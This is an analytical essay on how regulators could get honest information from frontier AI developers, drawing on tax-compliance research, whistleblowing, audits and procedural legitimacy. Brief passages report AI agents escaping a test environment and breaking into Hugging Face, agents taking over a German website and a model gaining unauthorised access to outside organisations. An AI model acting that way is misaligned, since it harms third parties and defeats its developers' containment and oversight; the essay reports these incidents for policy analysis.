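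A second experiment tested whether pressure on one company spreads to others. The authority took 5,600 very small firms suspected of evasion and told half that it would audit them. The warned firms' suppliers became about 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year before, but the warned firms' customers did not change. A firm that expects an audit wants its purchases on record, which exposes its suppliers. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only 27% of the group, so the result comes from the trading partners of 1,527 firms.

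Most Chilean firms keep these records in their own books and show them only in an audit, so a paper trail deters evasion only if the authority might compare the books. Pomeranz therefore calls the usual description of VAT as "self-enforcing" misleading.

Audits also seem to have a shorter effect where no outside information backs them up. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) followed Americans whom the IRS had randomly chosen for audits of their 2006 to 2009 returns. Tax payments rose substantially afterwards, but the effect was short-lived for income that no third party reported. In the 2015 draft, sole proprietors reported over $1,000 a year more business income in the first two years. The increase shrank in the third year, and from the fourth it was no longer clear that any remained. Taxable income as a whole, most of which third parties do report, was still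 about $1,200 higher after six years. The draft's results for wages alone are mixed, with one analysis showing a lasting increase and another showing an increase that faded after three years.

An audit lets the authority examine a sole proprietor closely once, but afterwards it again knows only what the proprietor chooses to report. If developers react in the same way, an inspection would improve their conduct for only a year or two unless the regulator had another source of information between inspections.

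### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had been running the models in a test environment and confirmed what had happened. The EU's AI Office was days away from gaining the power to investigate and fine model providers.

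Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". His remark appears in 高雅 (Gao Ya, 2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If he was right, the regulator depended on the company that caused the incident to disclose it publicly.

The incident is a useful case because outsiders could observe only part of it. A company that suffers a break-in can search its own systems for traces, but it cannot see how the developer set up the test, when the developer's staff noticed the problem or what they did next. In September the US senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour. Even his inquiry had to begin with questions to OpenAI. He sent the company 16, with a deadline of 1 October, according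 to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are the only source a regulator can use without the company's help that is likely to know about failed tests, overruled safety staff and unreleased models. An OpenAI employee could in principle have told a regulator about weak containment before the models reached Hugging Face.

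Economists have argued that whistleblowers make large firms more honest. An owner with two employees can agree with them to keep sales off the books, but a firm with thousands of employees and proper records cannot rely on everyone's silence. In Chile, smaller firms reacted more strongly to the audit letters, which suggests that they had been evading more. But Pomeranz found that up to two-thirds of the difference might be due to small firms selling more to consumers, so the Chilean result supports the argument only weakly.

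Frontier developers are large and keep written test records, both of which help a whistleblower. However, few employees may know about a particular result. Many also own shares whose value could fall if a release is late, and they may gain a lot from an early launch, whereas a clerk at a large shop gains nothing when the shop evades VAT.

By August 2026 the European Commission had a secure and confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, as Gao describes. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for handling safety risks from retaliation if they report certain serious dangers. These measures make reporting safer, but they don't require anyone to report. Unlike employers, who report wages every year whether or not anything is wrong, whistleblowers come forward rarely and usually after becoming convinced that something is wrong. A regulator therefore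 cannot treat silence as evidence that a company is following its safety framework.

### Customers and other businesses

The Commission can also learn about problems through two kinds of complaint. Anyone may complain about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's authority. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model may also complain if the model's provider falls short on technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. These complaints matter because the office has limited staff. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The official added that the office would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and citizens.

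Customers use a released model in more ways than any test covers. They can report dangerous answers, safeguards that fail, or an agent that acts against instructions. They can also show the regulator what the developer told them, so that the regulator can compare it with what the developer said elsewhere.

A customer's documents are weaker evidence here than in the Chilean paper trail, although in both cases a business with its own legal duties wants proper documents from its supplier. The buyer of a machine knows what it paid, so its receipt is independent evidence of the sale. An AI developer's customer does not know how the model performed in internal tests. Its documents contain the developer's account, so if that account is false, the customer's files and the regulator's will contain the same false information.

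In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model users who can find out, at a small cost, whether a developer's product is safe. In the model, AI becomes both safe and widely used if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check occasionally. Real customers can check an AI system's answers fairly easily, but most cannot find out whether the developer skipped a test for biological weapons risk.

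Customers know nothing about a model before its release. At Hugging Face, the harm came from models in a test environment, and the victim did not have to be a customer. A company in that position could use the public complaint tool, but only after the damage was done.

### Cloud and chip suppliers

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a supplier would find it hard to overlook. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of this capacity. Reaching Senate Bill 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would then take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A cloud company that rented out these chips would know how many it had rented out, for which dates, and how much it charged.

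A regulator could use such records to find a developer that had crossed the threshold without declaring it, or to learn that a new model was probably on the way. They are the only outside source that could routinely reveal that an unreleased model exists. But a regulator could learn almost nothing about safety from them, because the bill may look the same whether or not the developer tested the model carefully. A supplier may also be unable to tell whether a customer is training a new model or running an old one.

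Suppliers of computing power may also not be independent of the developers they would report on. An employer's report to the tax authority works because the employer has no interest in helping its staff evade tax. Amazon and Microsoft, however, have invested in developers that rent their computers, so they have a stake in those developers' success. Google trains models on chips it designed, in its own data centres, so there may be no outside party to ask.

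None of the Commission's three channels is specifically for cloud or chip suppliers, although a supplier could use the public complaint tool. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when foreign customers train certain large models. Regular reports of this kind would be much closer to Denmark's wage reports, but the proposal did not cover American developers.

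### Outside evaluators

Independent researchers can test a released model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the developer's claims, but they usually have too little access to determine whether the developer ran its own tests properly. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give more access set the terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and can influence when the work happens, what it covers and which findings are reported.

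An evaluator under contract with a developer may see a model before release, but this access depends on the developer's help, since the developer can refuse or end the contract. Government institutes also test models. Independent evaluators help a regulator most when they find a dangerous ability that the developer had said was absent, because the regulator then has a specific reason to ask for the developer's internal results.

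### Incident reports

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These reports can contain facts that outsiders lack, including the cause of the incident and the company's response. But the company writes the report and is the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. This makes the reports similar to self-reported income, where Danish taxpayers did nearly all their cheating.

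In September 2026, the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a recently discovered security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. That month the Commission was also investigating a May incident in which OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. A spokesperson said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

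The reporting duty may also have gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Outsiders would find it even harder to discover that an agent had escaped a test if it caused no visible harm, although the escape might reveal the same weakness in the developer's controls.

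Incidents that become public can help the regulator find the records it needs. In October 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI, about an incident involving Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

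The sequence resembles the Chilean system, in which outside records become useful when an authority can demand to see the company's own. But Chile's authority can compare the two sets of records even if nothing has gone wrong, while the AI Office started from two public incidents.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors obtain the missing information before an incident. The auditors would check developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with company policies, regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because an audit of released products alone would miss models used only internally, protection against theft and how the company makes safety decisions.

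The proposal asks for access to:

- the internal workings of models and the process of training them
- records of how the company divides its computing power
- governance records
- interviews with staff

What an auditor sees of this would depend on the scope of the audit and on which of four assurance levels it aims for. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. They want the developers of the most advanced models to reach Level 2 soon. Level 2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the organisation more fully. Levels 3 and 4, which are not yet feasible, would rely progressively less on trust.

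Developers have legitimate secrets, so the proposal would let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Audits would also expire, with a new release or a serious incident triggering a fresh review, and automated checks would monitor for changes in between. This could reduce the fading of compliance that DeBacker and colleagues found after one-off tax audits, if the checks are frequent enough for a developer to expect them.

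The main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that delivers bad news may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Wage reporting differs because an employee cannot replace an employer for reporting their pay accurately.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would make a dishonest audit riskier, but the auditor would still depend on the developer for its income. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, pay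 into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire and assign auditors, so that no company could reward an auditor for a favourable report.

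## Legitimacy: whether companies accept the regulator's authority

No matter how good its outside sources are, a regulator needs the company to hand over information that nobody else has, such as the results of a failed test. A company may do so because it fears a penalty, or because it accepts that the regulator has a right to ask. Researchers call this acceptance legitimacy, meaning the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed even by those who dislike its decisions.

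Legitimacy differs from trust, which is the belief that an authority acts fairly and for the common good. A developer might think well of the officials who want early access to its model but believe that they have no right to delay its release. A company can also accept an authority as legitimate while disliking its decisions. A company that loses a lawsuit usually pays the damages even if it thinks the judge got the case wrong, because it accepts the judge's right to decide. Legitimacy depends on what the people under an authority believe, so it also differs from legality, which depends on what the law allows and which a court can settle. Companies can resent a lawful order as an abuse of power or go along with one that a court would strike down.

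### From fair procedure to compliance

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law* that people accept an authority largely because of how it treats them, and less because of what they gain from its decisions. By his account, people look for four things:

- a chance to give their side before the authority decides
- neutral decisions, which rest on facts and consistent rules
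- respect for them and their rights
- good motives, meaning a sincere concern for the people affected

Suppose the tax office rejects a shopkeeper's claim for expenses. If an official listened to her explanation, applied the same rule as for other shops and politely gave reasons, she is more likely to think the office is acting in good faith. She then believes the office was entitled to make the decision, feels obliged to accept it, and pays. She also feels obliged to file next year's return accurately, even though nobody may check it. Tyler and colleagues (2015) make a similar case for police forces. They contrast the expense and mixed results of surveillance and punishment with the "willing deference" that people show to police they consider legitimate.

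Any of these steps could fail. The shopkeeper might find the official fair and still think the tax is unjust, or feel obliged to pay but not have the money. A survey of attitudes tests only the early steps, so testing the last one requires data on what people filed or paid.

### Australians who refused to pay

In the 1990s, promoters in Australia sold investment schemes whose main attraction was a large tax deduction. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) later treated the schemes as tax avoidance and sent revised tax bills to the 42,000 people who had invested. Most resisted the ATO's attempts to collect. In *An examination of taxpayers' attitudes towards the Australian tax system*, Murphy compared survey answers from 2,301 investors and 2,040 people from the general population. The investors were more disillusioned with the tax system, more hostile to the ATO and more likely to resent paying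 tax. Murphy attributes their resistance partly to the way the ATO handled the dispute.

The survey cannot show how much of the investors' hostility came from the way the ATO treated them and how much came from its demands for money. Unlike most other taxpayers, the investors had received an unwelcome bill, so some hostility was likely even if the ATO treated them considerately. People who buy aggressive tax schemes may also have disliked tax before they dealt with the ATO over the schemes.

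Murphy also interviewed 29 of the investors for *Procedural justice and tax compliance*. Many said they had defied the ATO because they thought its procedures were unfair. This is closer to the mechanism Tyler describes, but someone who owes back taxes has a reason to present refusal as a matter of principle. In *The role of trust in nurturing compliance*, which uses survey data from 2,292 people accused of tax avoidance, Murphy argues that people who see a regulator as fair come to trust its motives and then defer to it voluntarily. On that view, trust is one route to legitimacy, which is why surveys often find the two together.

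### Fairer reminder letters

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly giving similar people different treatment. Wenzel (2006) did this in *A Letter from the Tax Office* with 2,052 Australian small business owners who had missed the deadline for a quarterly tax form. The ATO sent some of them its standard reminder, a brisk notice that the form was overdue and that penalties applied. Others got the same notice with an explanation of why the ATO collects tax and imposes penalties. A third group got the notice with considerate statements that the ATO believed the recipient was honest, understood that times could be difficult and did not want to make things harder.

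Before the experiment, 199 economics students had read versions of the letters and rated both new ones as fairer than the standard one. In the experiment, about 45.8% of taxpayers who got the standard letter filed within the next few weeks, compared with about 51.4% of those who got the considerate one. The explanatory letter did almost as well, though its effect alone fell just short of statistical significance. Together, the two new letters beat the standard one by more than chance would easily explain.

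Wenzel's figures are compatible with a gain from the considerate letter of almost nothing or as much as about 11 percentage points. His *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters* also reports a larger experiment with nine versions of the letter, each sent to 500 late filers. Some versions mentioned a right to explanation or to considerate treatment under the Taxpayers' Charter, the ATO's statement of what taxpayers can expect from it. He calls the overall evidence "weak and inconsistent". Individuals again filed more often after either of the fairer letters. Among companies and other organisations, mentioning a right to considerate treatment raised filing somewhat, while an explanatory letter that mentioned a right to explanation lowered it somewhat.

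The experiments are limited evidence about frontier developers for two reasons. Wenzel excluded taxpayers whose accountants handled these forms, because the tone of a letter probably matters less when a professional opens it. At an AI company, a lawyer would open it. The experiments also mainly measured whether people filed a form, not whether they filled it in truthfully. The equivalent for a developer would be publishing its safety framework on time, which is much easier than reporting a bad test result.

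### Moral appeals compared with audit threats

Tax authorities have more often tried to raise compliance by appealing to people's conscience, with discouraging results. The 1995 Minnesota experiment, best known for its audit threats, also included two letters that contained only appeals. Coleman found a modest effect from the letter about other people's honesty. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod analysed the same mailing in *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (2001) and found little evidence of an overall effect, although some groups seemed to respond. Those group results may be due to chance, because a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will usually find a group that appears to respond.

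*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined about 70 randomised trials of messages to taxpayers. In a typical trial, about a quarter of taxpayers complied without any message, and a plain reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with the reminder alone, adding a moral message, such as an appeal to fairness or a statement that most people pay, raised compliance by 1.4 points. Adding a warning about audits or penalties instead raised it by 3.2 points.

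On average the effects lasted only a couple of months. They may also be smaller than reported, because Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) found signs, in a working-paper version of their study, that researchers report favourable results selectively. Messages worked better on people who were already late, which may help explain why Wenzel's letters had more effect than the ones in Minnesota.

These trials do not directly test Tyler's theory, because a letter saying that taxes pay for schools does not give anyone a hearing or make the authority more neutral. Antinyan and Asatryan note that moral motives may matter a great deal for compliance but be too deep-rooted for a letter to change. Changing them might require a government to provide better services or make sure that others pay their share. The trials are therefore strong evidence against moral messages as a cheap substitute for enforcement,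 but only weak evidence against fair treatment.

### Fair treatment of organisations

Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of the theory on organisations. After Australia's federal government took over nursing home inspections in 1987, teams visited each home and rated it on 31 standards of care. Makkai and Braithwaite obtained ratings from two inspections of each of 341 homes, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, and asked the directors how fair the process had been.

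Directors who thought the process fair tended to be more satisfied with the inspection programme (a correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Their satisfaction was almost unrelated to the home's rating at the first inspection (0.01) and only slightly related to it at the second (0.15). This suggests that directors could separate fair treatment from a good result. But they answered the questions about fairness and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, so contented directors may have given favourable answers throughout.

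Compliance, however, did not improve more in homes whose directors rated the process as fair overall, or in homes whose directors expected inspectors to detect and punish breaches. The only element of fairness associated with improvement was the directors' belief that they had some say in the process. Compliance also improved more when inspectors praised often.

Makkai and Braithwaite think it unlikely that directors who had a say merely talked the inspectors into better ratings, because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed very closely. Only one of several elements showed a positive result, which could be luck, though the researchers had predicted from watching inspections that this element would matter. They were cautious about applying the results elsewhere because most directors respected the inspectors and agreed with nearly all their ratings.

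The head of an American nursing home association said that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money from the residents' food budget and blame the officials. The AI equivalent would be a developer that cuts its safety team to pay a fine it resents.

Fair treatment clearly affects what people think of an authority, but it changes their behaviour less reliably. In the best experimental evidence, it raised the filing rate for a simple form by a few percentage points. The best evidence on organisations suggests that having a say matters more than fairness in general.

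### Washington and the frontier developers in 2026

The US government first asked AI developers to cooperate and then, within days, used compulsion. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market.

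On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies were to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and then design a process through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for review up to 30 days before release. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights highlights this clause in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* but still welcomes the order, arguing that a government test for when a model has become dangerous would be a sound basis for oversight.

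Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports.

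On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said it disagreed. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

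On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with leading AI companies but said they would not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies over the secrecy, complaining that the government had shared "almost no details" about how the framework works, who takes part or what legal authority it rests on.

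The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) both argue that the system was voluntary in name only. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the export regulations were a strained legal basis for the June directive, partly because the government had itself withdrawn a rule that would have covered models' weights. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Anthropic nevertheless complied with the directive at once. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may obey an order that is legally doubtful and that it considers unfair.

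### The four criteria applied

The government has given AI companies some chance to be heard, but not much. The 12 June directive took effect before any public process in which Anthropic could have answered it. The government's best defence is urgency. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive followed a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). If people could have used the flaw for cyberattacks, they could have done so during the weeks a hearing would have taken. Regulators in other fields also order recalls first and hear objections afterwards. After the directive, Anthropic worked with the government, and the controls ended after 18 days. In August there was no emergency, yet officials presented the companies with a finished framework. If the nursing home results carry over, the chance to be heard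 is the element of legitimacy most likely to affect how companies behave.

Neutrality is harder to judge because outsiders cannot see the rules. Transformer objects that the June directive followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. The August framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who say it does not clearly define the term. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government is deciding who gets a head start. Anthropic's bad relationship with the administration raised the suspicion that officials had singled it out. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against this, although OpenAI received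 a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

Respect, in Tyler's sense, includes giving people reasons. The government cited national security, but according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the Commerce Department never explained the controls. Wenzel's explanatory letter contained only a few sentences on why the ATO was writing and why penalties exist, and readers found it fairer than the standard notice. The government could have given Anthropic a similar general explanation without revealing how to exploit the model. It may have said more in private, and little is known about how officials spoke to the company.

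The government's motives are the most contested point. The government had a serious reason to act, because models that find and exploit software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the executive order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with security risks it could not ignore. But given the history between Anthropic and the administration, Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June directive was about safety or about hurting a company the government disliked.

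Secrecy makes such doubts hard to dispel, though some of it is reasonable. If the government published its cyberattack test, developers could train models to pass it, and hostile states could learn which abilities American agencies fear most. Neither reason justifies hiding which companies are covered, how long a review takes, what legal authority it rests on or how a company can appeal. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that keeping the framework private violates the rule of law. Another objection, raised in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, is that most staff at AI labs lack the security clearance to learn how the process works. The government also reduced outside scrutiny by telling CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

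None of this yet shows that low legitimacy reduced compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI both did what the government wanted, and companies acting out of fear would have done the same. Tyler's theory predicts problems when the government depends on goodwill, such as when it needs a developer to report a worrying result without being asked. The framework could provide some evidence because submitting models is voluntary. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies outside the August briefings will not take part. If they don't, it may be because they know too little about the process rather than because they reject the government's authority.

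### When a complaint of unfairness is a bargaining move

A few weeks' delay can cost a frontier developer a great deal, so the developer has a reason to call a process unfair even if it is fair. A complaint could be an easy opening move to persuade officials to shorten a review. Blumenthal and colleagues suggested that wealthy taxpayers similarly begin an audit with a low figure.

A self-interested complaint can still be true, so a regulator has to look for evidence that does not depend on the company's word. It can check the record to see whether the government had published a threshold before 12 June. It can also consider who else objects. The Cato Institute favours small government and the Center for American Progress generally supports regulation, yet both criticised the US framework, and neither has a model waiting for release. Both have political aims, but their agreement makes it less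 likely that the complaint is only a negotiating tactic.

The remedy a company requests also helps show whether it cares about fair procedure. A developer that wants published thresholds for everyone is asking for rules that could later delay its own models, whereas one that only wants its own restrictions lifted may care little about procedure. Many requests combine concern for fairness with self-interest. Publishing the American rulebook would give the smaller labs that want to see it a fairer process, and it would also remove a competitive disadvantage for them.

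A regulator can learn more about companies' objections by fixing the problem they object to. If the US government published everything except the contents of its cyberattack test, companies that objected to the secrecy would have little left to complain about. Any that still objected would have to argue against the reviews themselves or explain what was still unfair.

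## How trust and power combine

A regulator uses inspections and fair treatment at the same time, and each can change the effect of the other. A surprise inspection may persuade a company that the regulator can catch violations, but also that the regulator thinks the company is dishonest. *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) proposed a model of how the two combine, which tax researchers call the slippery slope framework.

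### The slippery slope framework

In this model, power is taxpayers' own estimate of how well the authority can detect and punish evasion. An authority with many auditors has little power if taxpayers don't believe the auditors find anything. Trust is their belief that the authority has good intentions.

Kirchler and colleagues drew tax compliance as the height of a surface above a square floor, with power increasing along one side of the floor and trust along the other. The surface is lowest where both are low, because people there evade whenever they expect to gain from it. If power grows while trust stays low, evasion becomes less worthwhile and enforced compliance rises. If trust grows instead, willing compliance rises, as more people accept that they ought to pay. Both slopes flatten towards the top, so each further increase in power or trust adds less compliance than the one before.

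Either maximum power or maximum trust would be enough on its own to get full compliance. An authority with maximum power can force everyone to comply, whatever they think of it, while people who trust it completely comply whether or not anyone checks. Between these extremes, trust matters most when the authority is weak, and power matters most when people distrust it.

The name, which Henk Elffers introduced at a conference in Leiden in 2006, refers to the way compliance tends to slide when an authority has neither maximum power nor maximum trust, as is the case for every real authority. Suppose taxpayers lose some trust in the tax office. They start to see a routine audit as an accusation, feel entitled to hide a little income and stop helping the auditors. The tax office responds with a more thorough audit, which the taxpayers take as proof that it was treating them unfairly.

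Trust and power can also strengthen each other in an upward spiral. People who trust the authority may report tax evaders, which makes evasion easier to detect, and honest taxpayers who see the authority punish evaders may trust it more. Kirchler and colleagues consider an upward spiral much harder to achieve, because trust is easier to lose than to gain.

When a regulator gains power but loses trust, the effect on compliance depends on how much of each it had to begin with. A distrusted regulator has little trust to lose and should gain from stricter inspections. A trusted regulator with few inspectors could lose more willing compliance than it gains in enforced compliance, unless its power becomes so great that trust hardly matters. Cutting inspections to win trust is also risky, because companies that had complied mainly out of fear could stop complying before they come to trust the regulator.

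A developer's motive for complying matters even when the level of compliance is the same. Enforced compliance requires costly audits, and Kirchler and colleagues argue that audits and fines may limit illegal tax evasion but not lawful tax avoidance. A developer that complies only out of fear might run every test listed in its safety framework but skip an obviously relevant one that nobody had thought to include.

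### An experiment in 44 countries

*Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) tested the framework on 14,509 students between 2011 and 2013. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of Varosia, an invented country with the same size and population as their own. In these descriptions, the authorities were either trusted or distrusted and either powerful or weak.

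Trusted authorities were open with citizens, gave free tax advice and cared about people's opinions. Powerful ones had a large budget, prosecuted tax crimes effectively and imposed heavy fines. The students then imagined paying tax in Varosia as self-employed business owners and answered questions on a nine-point scale. The table shows how far their average answers differed from those of students who read about weak and distrusted authorities.

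| Answer | Trusted but weak | Powerful but distrusted | Trusted and powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to pay honestly | +1.43 | +1.64 | +2.70 |
| Willing compliance | +0.85 | −0.26 | +1.07 |
| Enforced compliance | +0.07 | +2.63 | +2.48 |
| Intention to evade | −0.56 | −0.27 | −0.98 |

Trust and power each made students more inclined to pay honestly when the other was low. Together they added 2.70 points, less than the 3.07-point sum of their separate effects. This fits the surface that Kirchler and colleagues drew, where each matters less when the other is high. Batrancea and colleagues had expected the opposite, partly because a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange had found that punishment works better where trust is high. Some of the shortfall may come from the scale, since a student who already answers 8 or 9 has little room to go higher.

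Trust raised the intention to pay honestly in all 44 countries, and power did so in every country except Pakistan. Power's effect varied more, from 0.70 points in India to 3.08 in Japan. The combined effect was clearly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects in only 13 countries.

Trust had a larger effect relative to power when the questions were concrete. The researchers measured the intention to evade with five short scenarios, such as one in which a customer pays cash and doesn't want an invoice. Trust reduced this intention about twice as much as power did, but both effects were much smaller than those on the general intention to pay honestly. People may find it easier to promise honesty in general than to turn down a particular chance to cheat.

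These figures also suggest what might happen to an authority that gains power and loses trust. Students who read about powerful but distrusted authorities were 0.21 points more inclined to pay honestly than those who read about trusted but weak ones. However, their willing compliance was 1.11 points lower and their intention to evade was 0.29 points higher. The experiment could not test the downward spiral, because it compared different groups of students and none of them saw an authority change.

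### Whether power destroys trust

In the experiment, describing an authority as powerful raised students' trust in it, which does not fit the common objection that strict enforcement destroys trust. Trust rose slightly, by 0.25 points, when the authority was distrusted, and by about 1.04 points when the description already made it sound trustworthy. Students apparently thought better of an authority that could catch tax criminals.

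This is evidence against the claim that power always destroys trust. But the students read about an authority that was good at prosecuting tax crime, not one that had audited them without reason or treated them as suspects.

When people distrusted the authority, its power reduced willing compliance by 0.26 points, although the drop was clear in only 13 countries. Fear may therefore replace people's own reasons to pay without lowering their trust in the authority.

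When the authority was trusted, power instead raised willing compliance by 0.22 points. As a rough estimate, the 1.04-point rise in trust that came with power could explain this gain. Describing a weak authority as trustworthy raised trust by 3.04 points and willing compliance by 0.85, or about 0.28 per point of trust. At that rate, a 1.04-point rise in trust would raise willing compliance by 0.29, more than the observed 0.22.

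The experiment also contradicts the claim that trust and power each need the other to work. Trust raised honest intentions even when the authority was weak, and power raised them even when it was distrusted, so a regulator that lacks one can partly make up for it with the other. But power increased willing compliance only when trust was high, which gives a regulator that wants companies to act without being asked a particular reason to build trust.

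All of these results concern intentions, since nobody in the experiment paid tax. Most participants were between 18 and 25 and probably had little experience of tax authorities, though Batrancea and colleagues note that students and taxpayers reasoned similarly in earlier research. They assigned the descriptions at random, so they can be fairly confident that the descriptions caused the differences in intentions. But no company took part, and a company's decision may involve managers, lawyers and shareholders with different interests.

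The large effect on enforced compliance is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Students read that Varosia fines evaders heavily, then rated their agreement with statements such as that they would pay because the punishments were severe. Their agreement may show little more than that they understood the description.

### Two kinds of power and two kinds of trust

If power can raise or lower trust, a useful theory has to explain when it does each. In *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers*, Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler (2015) tried to explain this by distinguishing two kinds of power and two kinds of trust.

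Coercive power works through punishments and rewards, while legitimate power works through expertise, useful information and an accepted right to give instructions. A tax office can have both, for example by explaining the rules well and fining people who break them. Reasoned trust is a deliberate judgement that the authority is competent and means well. Automatic trust, which the researchers call implicit trust, is closer to a habit, in which a taxpayer cooperates without considering whether the tax office deserves to be trusted.

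According to Gangl and colleagues, coercive power and automatic trust weaken each other. The threat of a fine makes people calculate, which interrupts their automatic trust, while people who trust automatically see little need for threats. Legitimate power and reasoned trust strengthen each other, because a competent and helpful office gives people reasons to trust it, and people who trust it accept its authority more readily.

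The effect of coercion on reasoned trust depends on whether the authority also has legitimate power. Honest taxpayers feel protected when a competent tax office punishes only evaders, but fines from an incompetent office look random, and honest people may fear that they will be fined next.

Gangl and colleagues expect these combinations to produce different relationships between taxpayers and the authority:

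- **Coercive power** leads to a hostile relationship of "cops and robbers", in which people start evading again if the authority weakens.
- **Legitimate power and reasoned trust** lead to a relationship like that between a service and its clients. It can survive an occasional mistake by the authority, but needs elaborate rules and a lot of administration.
- **Automatic trust** leads people to follow the spirit of the law as well as its wording. Its weakness is that cheats can exploit an authority that seems unwilling to punish anyone.

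Automatic trust would be especially useful to an AI regulator because precise safety rules are hard to write. But it develops through years of good experience, which AI regulators and frontier developers have had little time to build up.

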